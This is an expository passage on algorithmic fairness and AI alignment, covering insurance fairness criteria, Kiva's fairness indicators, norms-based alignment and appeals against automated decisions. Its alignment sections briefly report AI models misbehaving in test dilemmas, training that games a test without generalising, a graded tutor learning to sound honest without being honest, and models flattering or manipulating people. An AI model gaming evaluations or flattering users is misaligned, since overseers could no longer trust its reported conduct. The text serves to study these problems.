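| Prioritarianism | Maximise the total, counting the worst-off group *k* times | R if *k* is 2, Q if *k* is 5 |
| Sufficientarianism | Bring every group up to a minimum, here 5 | Q or R |

Car insurance is a good test of the approach. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, includes an argument written with Michele Loi about which criterion private insurers should use. It starts from the purpose of private insurance, which is to let people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck by agreement, but careful drivers have not agreed to subsidise reckless ones.

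That premise answers most of the four questions. The harm to a customer is the premium, the groups might be men and women, and only a higher risk justifies a higher premium, so people with equal risks should pay equal premiums. Insurers have long used the term "actuarial fairness" for the ideal that each customer's premium should equal their expected claims.

Nobody can observe an individual's risk. A 20-year-old woman belongs to the class of 20-year-olds and to the class of women, and the two have different accident rates. Her own record shows only whether she crashed. Insurers therefore need a criterion they can check with the data they have.

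Suppose that every accident costs £4,000 and that each year careful drivers have a 5% chance of an accident and reckless drivers have a 15% chance. Their expected annual claims are then £200 and £600. Half the men and a quarter of the women are reckless. The table tests an insurer that knows which drivers are reckless and charges everyone exactly their expected claims.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Men | Women |
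|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Average premium | £400 | £300 |
| Equal error rates | Average premium of drivers who had no accident | £389 | £292 |
| Sufficiency | Average claims of drivers who pay £200 | £200 | £200 |

This insurer is perfectly fair by the actuarial standard, yet it fails the first two criteria.

To meet demographic parity while charging equal risks equally, the insurer would have to charge everyone the same. If careful drivers pay *L* and reckless ones pay *H*, men pay (*L* + *H*)/2 on average and women pay (3*L* + *H*)/4, and these are equal only when *L* equals *H*. With as many men as women, everyone would pay £350. Careful drivers cost only £200 to insure, so many would leave, and if they all left, the insurer would need £600 from each of the others. Many states make people stay in a shared scheme for health care, but a private insurer can't force its customers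 to stay.

The table's version of equal error rates sorts drivers by whether they crashed. Baumann finds this absurd, because the point of insurance is that your share of the cost should not depend on whether you turn out to be unlucky.

The remaining criterion is sufficiency, which is related to calibration. It requires that people who pay the same premium claim the same amount on average, whatever their group. An insurer can check this. If men who pay £400 claim an average of £400 a year and women who pay £400 claim £300, the women are paying too much.

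Passing this test is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. Baumann accepts that errors against individuals can cancel out within a group. In an extreme case, an insurer could ignore how people drive and charge every man £400 and every woman £300. No man and woman would pay the same premium, so there would be nothing to compare, and each premium would match its group's average claims. A careful man with expected claims of £200 would still pay £400. The test can also miss a real difference, especially when there are few customers.

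The argument also depends heavily on its first premise. A European Court of Justice ruling has barred insurers in the European Union from using sex to set premiums since 2012. An insurer there with no other evidence of who was reckless would charge everybody £350. Women who paid that would cost £300 on average and men £400, so sufficiency would count the result as unfair to women. The obvious correction is to charge women less than men, which the Court's rule treats as discrimination. More data on claims can't resolve that conflict, because it is about whether women should share the cost of men's accidents.

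Working through the questions can still prevent mistakes. In a hypothetical case from Baumann and colleagues, a new drug cures cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. Over the next year, an untreated patient loses 0.4 of a year of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8 and a treated patient without them loses nothing. Treatment therefore helps only patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, and fewer patients in the minority group meet that threshold. Demographic parity, which is meant to be fair to the minority, would require the hospital to treat more minority patients. One with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects would then lose 0.56 of a year on average instead of 0.4. Maximin would forbid this because it is based on how treatment affects patients rather than how many are treated.

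Nobody has yet shown that institutions make better decisions with these four questions than without them. The framework also leaves out some ideas of justice. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) states the egalitarian ideal for individuals, and notes that people linked group criteria to it only retroactively. A group in which one person gets 10 and another gets nothing has the same average as a group in which both get 5. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also can't see how to include theories such as Robert Nozick's, which judges a distribution by how people came to hold what they have.

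### Asking people what to count

Somebody has to answer the four questions. In value-sensitive design, engineers try to identify what matters to people before they decide what a system should do.

Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Separating facts and evaluation*, look for those values in the field where a system will be used. They first record the facts about its data, its algorithm and how people use it. Then they ask experienced practitioners what their field contributes to society and which ways of making that contribution are unacceptable. For example, a teacher wants to interest her students but shouldn't lie to do it.

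This can reveal that one goal has replaced another, which accuracy figures don't show. Parole is usually meant to help prisoners return to society, so even a perfect predictor of crime could distract a parole board from that purpose. An algorithm that gives people what they like may suit advertising, but part of a journalist's job is to report what readers would rather not know.

In November 2020, 52 researchers and practitioners tried the method on cases from fields such as law, medicine and journalism. They listed goals and values but got stuck on how to trade one against another. Many also objected that the lists ignored the pursuit of profit. Jenkins and colleagues want feedback from the people affected, but the method starts with practitioners. This is a further risk, since police officers might agree on goals that the people they stop would reject.

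A more recent study concerns Kiva, an American non-profit through which people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. Kiva's recommender system influences which borrowers lenders see. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. The employees planned search results for a new lender and emails for an existing one. They chose the three factors that mattered most for fairness, considered how each would affect borrowers and lenders, and discussed how Kiva could tell whether it had succeeded.

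The researchers sorted the answers using a theory of organisational justice that covers who gets what, how decisions are made and how people are treated.

| Kind of justice | A difficulty the employees raised | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional (treatment) | A clear photo of a smiling face attracts lenders, which is hard on other borrowers | Emotion conveyed by photos, depth and quality of information |
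| Procedural (decisions) | Kiva can promote neglected loans or leave the choice to lenders | Time left to fund a loan, share of lenders who search for themselves |
| Distributive (outcomes) | Funding figures may not match people's sense of fairness | Lender's risk against borrower's benefit, feedback on fairness |

Comparing funding rates between countries would not have revealed most of this. One employee suggested moving loans around the site, the way a farmers' market rotates its stalls, so that everyone gets a good spot in turn. Another worried that Kiva would be "playing God" if it decided for lenders which loans deserved their money.

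Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues wanted to escape a narrow, numerical idea of fairness, yet their study ends with a list of things to measure. This need not defeat their purpose, because they want the indicators to start conversations between co-workers who worry about different people, and nobody proposes to train the recommender to maximise the indicators. If the share of lenders who do their own searching fell sharply, someone would have to ask why, and the answer might be that the recommendations had improved.

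A measure meant to aid discussion risks becoming a target. In the experiments on surrogation, managers sometimes treated a measure as the goal simply because it was there. There is a hint of this in the workshops, where one of the most popular indicators of fairness was lender conversion, roughly how many people become regular lenders. The employees reasoned that more lenders would mean more loans for borrowers, which is plausible. But any online business tracks conversion, and Kiva could probably raise it by showing only the most appealing borrowers.

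The absence of borrowers and lenders is a bigger weakness than the numbers. Privacy rules kept the researchers from contacting lenders, and working with borrowers in dozens of countries would have raised practical and ethical difficulties. Employees spoke for both groups, so their indicators could all miss something that any borrower would have noticed. The planned dashboard is also not yet in place, so there is no evidence yet that the indicators change what Kiva does.

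### Norms and values in place of a reward

No single field defines a good answer for a chatbot, but its training needs some signal of what counts as one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, that signal is one number learned from people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target even if a model learns them perfectly. A preference does not include the reason for it, and some values may have no common scale. They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role.

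Many pupils would give high ratings to an AI homework tutor that wrote their essays, so a reward learned from ratings would favour it. Under the alternative, pupils, parents and teachers would first agree on what a tutor owes a pupil. They might decide, for example, that it should explain without writing the essay and admit when it does not know something. Developers would then train and test the system against those duties. The pupil's preferences would still matter, but only for choosing among replies that met the duties. The duties would act like constraints in an optimisation problem, so a pupil's approval could not make up for breaching them.

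*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to institutions. An AI system may do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm, because the operator's goals conflict with other people's. The paper therefore proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, using "thick models of value". These models have enough structure to separate lasting values from passing wants and to apply a value in a new situation, whereas a preference ranking records only that someone chose one thing over another. Someone who clicks on celebrity gossip every night may still care about being well informed, but a news service can't learn that from the clicks.

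Much of this remains a proposal, but Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested one way of collecting such values in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A chatbot asks people how an AI should respond in a difficult conversation, for example with someone considering an abortion, and helps them put the value behind their answer into words. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another became wiser. Their judgements link the values into a "moral graph", which gives more weight to those that many people consider wiser. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% felt that the process represented them well. This is encouraging about the process, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the graph would give better advice.

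Standards and graphs also have to be put into a form that a computer can train on. If a second model grades each reply against the agreed duties, its grade is still a score, and the tutor may learn phrases that earn high marks for honesty without being honest. A written duty still has an advantage over a bare preference score because people can read it, dispute it and check the grades against it.

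Roles are not always a safe guide either, because new roles have no settled standards and the standards of old ones may be bad. For example, many doctors used to think it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. Negotiation is supposed to correct such norms, but it will do so only if patients are included and have some power.

### Teaching a model why

Another approach is to train a model on the reasons for good conduct and see whether it behaves better in situations that the training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of this approach on older Claude models. One test measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on similar cases improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas generalised better, and almost eliminated its own misbehaviour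 on the test. It also helped to train on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

The first result is a small-scale Goodhart failure. The success of the advice is more surprising, since helping someone else with a dilemma is quite different from facing one. This success doesn't prove that the model now acts for the reasons it learned, because a model could pick up good habits from such advice without acting for those reasons. For most purposes, the habits would be enough if they lasted in unfamiliar situations.

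In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, an update from Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier study, which found only that some kinds of training carry over better than others. A developer who trains on reasons still needs audits that look nothing like the training material.

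### Explanation, appeal and the choice of goals

People who can't agree on what is fair may still agree on how to make decisions and correct mistakes. Narayanan uses the term "algorithmic bureaucracies" for organisations that divide this work between officials and software. He thinks many technologists wrongly imagine that a bureaucracy's leaders set the goals, experts find the policy that best achieves them, and junior staff apply it. On this view, software could take over everything except setting the goals.

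Officials seldom state their goals separately from their policies. Software needs an explicit objective, and if nobody with the authority to choose one does, engineers may pick whatever is easiest to program. But Charles Lindblom argued that people often learn how they weigh two values only by comparing actual policies. Narayanan proposes setting goals while building and testing the models, so that people can see what each choice would do.

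The school district could try this with its tutoring. It might draw up one list of the pupils most likely to fail, another of those whom tutoring would help most and a third that mixes the two. Parents and teachers would see who gained and who lost under each. Some who had favoured the greatest total benefit might change their minds when they saw that the pupils struggling most got nothing. The district could then revise the lists and ask again. This takes longer than choosing a loss function, and it gives considerable power to whoever draws up the lists, because people can choose only from the options they are shown.

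Junior staff also do more than apply rules. Viana Ferguson, a content moderator for Facebook, came across a photo of a white family with a Black child and a caption implying that the child was a pet. She couldn't persuade her manager to remove it, because no rule covered a picture and caption that were offensive only in combination. Judges who overrule a risk score often have a moral reason that the score leaves out, such as a defendant's youth.

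Discretion doesn't always improve decisions. In one study that Narayanan cites, only 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm's predictions when they overrode it. That comparison is a little unfair to the other judges, since one who releases a young defendant out of mercy may know the risk. But it is a reason not to assume that including a human in the process will correct its mistakes.

Explanation and appeal give some of this power to the person affected. The institution tells her what it decided, on what grounds and from which records. She can then point out an error, and a reviewer with the authority to change the decision reconsiders it. Narayanan observes that developers have been more willing to fix statistical disparities than to offer these protections. Appeals require staff, and cutting staff costs is a main reason for automating. He and a colleague have repeatedly seen vendors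 sell a tool as fully automatic, then respond to its errors by citing small print requiring a human to make the final decision.

The cost of appeals should therefore count when an institution chooses a model. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 500 people a year. It hears 1,500 appeals at £50 each, which correct four fifths of the errors. A more accurate but less transparent model would wrongly refuse only 450 people, though reviewers would need three times as long to understand each decision.

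| | Simple model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly refused | 500 | 450 |
| Still refused after appeals | 100 | 90 |
| Cost of 1,500 appeals | £75,000 | £225,000 |

The office would pay £150,000 more to spare ten people a lasting error. It could probably do more good by spending that money to help people appeal, since those who most need a benefit may be the least able to challenge a refusal.

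Narayanan imagines software that could do part of this work by explaining decisions, correcting wrong records and passing unusual cases to a person. In August 2025 he thought such systems were some way off, partly because language models might discuss a policy fluently without understanding it and might flatter or manipulate the people they dealt with. Models have become much more capable since then, but later experiments suggest that flattery is still a problem.

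An appeal can correct a mistake in applying a rule, but not a mistake in the rule itself. If the young liver patient in Britain had been able to appeal, a reviewer might have told her, correctly, that the formula had worked as intended. Counting only five years of life was a choice about goals. Narayanan thinks such choices belong to democratic politics, which he takes to include public debate as well as elections. He says the same about how far Amazon should go to make up for the effects of segregation on its delivery map. In his view, scholars should try to change public opinion instead of settling the answer among themselves.

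Public choice has an authority that a formula lacks, but it doesn't guarantee justice. Narayanan notes that redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States, which has limited what fairness campaigners can achieve. A majority may also choose a goal that wrongs a minority, so popularity, like a metric, is only a proxy for justice. Some duties, such as letting an accused person answer the charge, are valuable partly because a majority can't easily vote them away. Consulting people also doesn't necessarily give them a choice. Amsterdam consulted its council of welfare recipients about the fraud model and continued despite their objections.

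Sometimes an institution can avoid much of the difficulty by predicting less. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by helping more people than by identifying the neediest more precisely. Suppose the school district has £100,000 and tutoring costs £500 per pupil. If it spends £30,000 on a model, it can tutor 140 pupils, and if 60% of them need the help, it reaches 84 who do. If it instead used a simple published rule based on grades, it could tutor 200. Even if only 45% of them needed the help, it would reach 90 who did, and any parent could check how the pupils were chosen.
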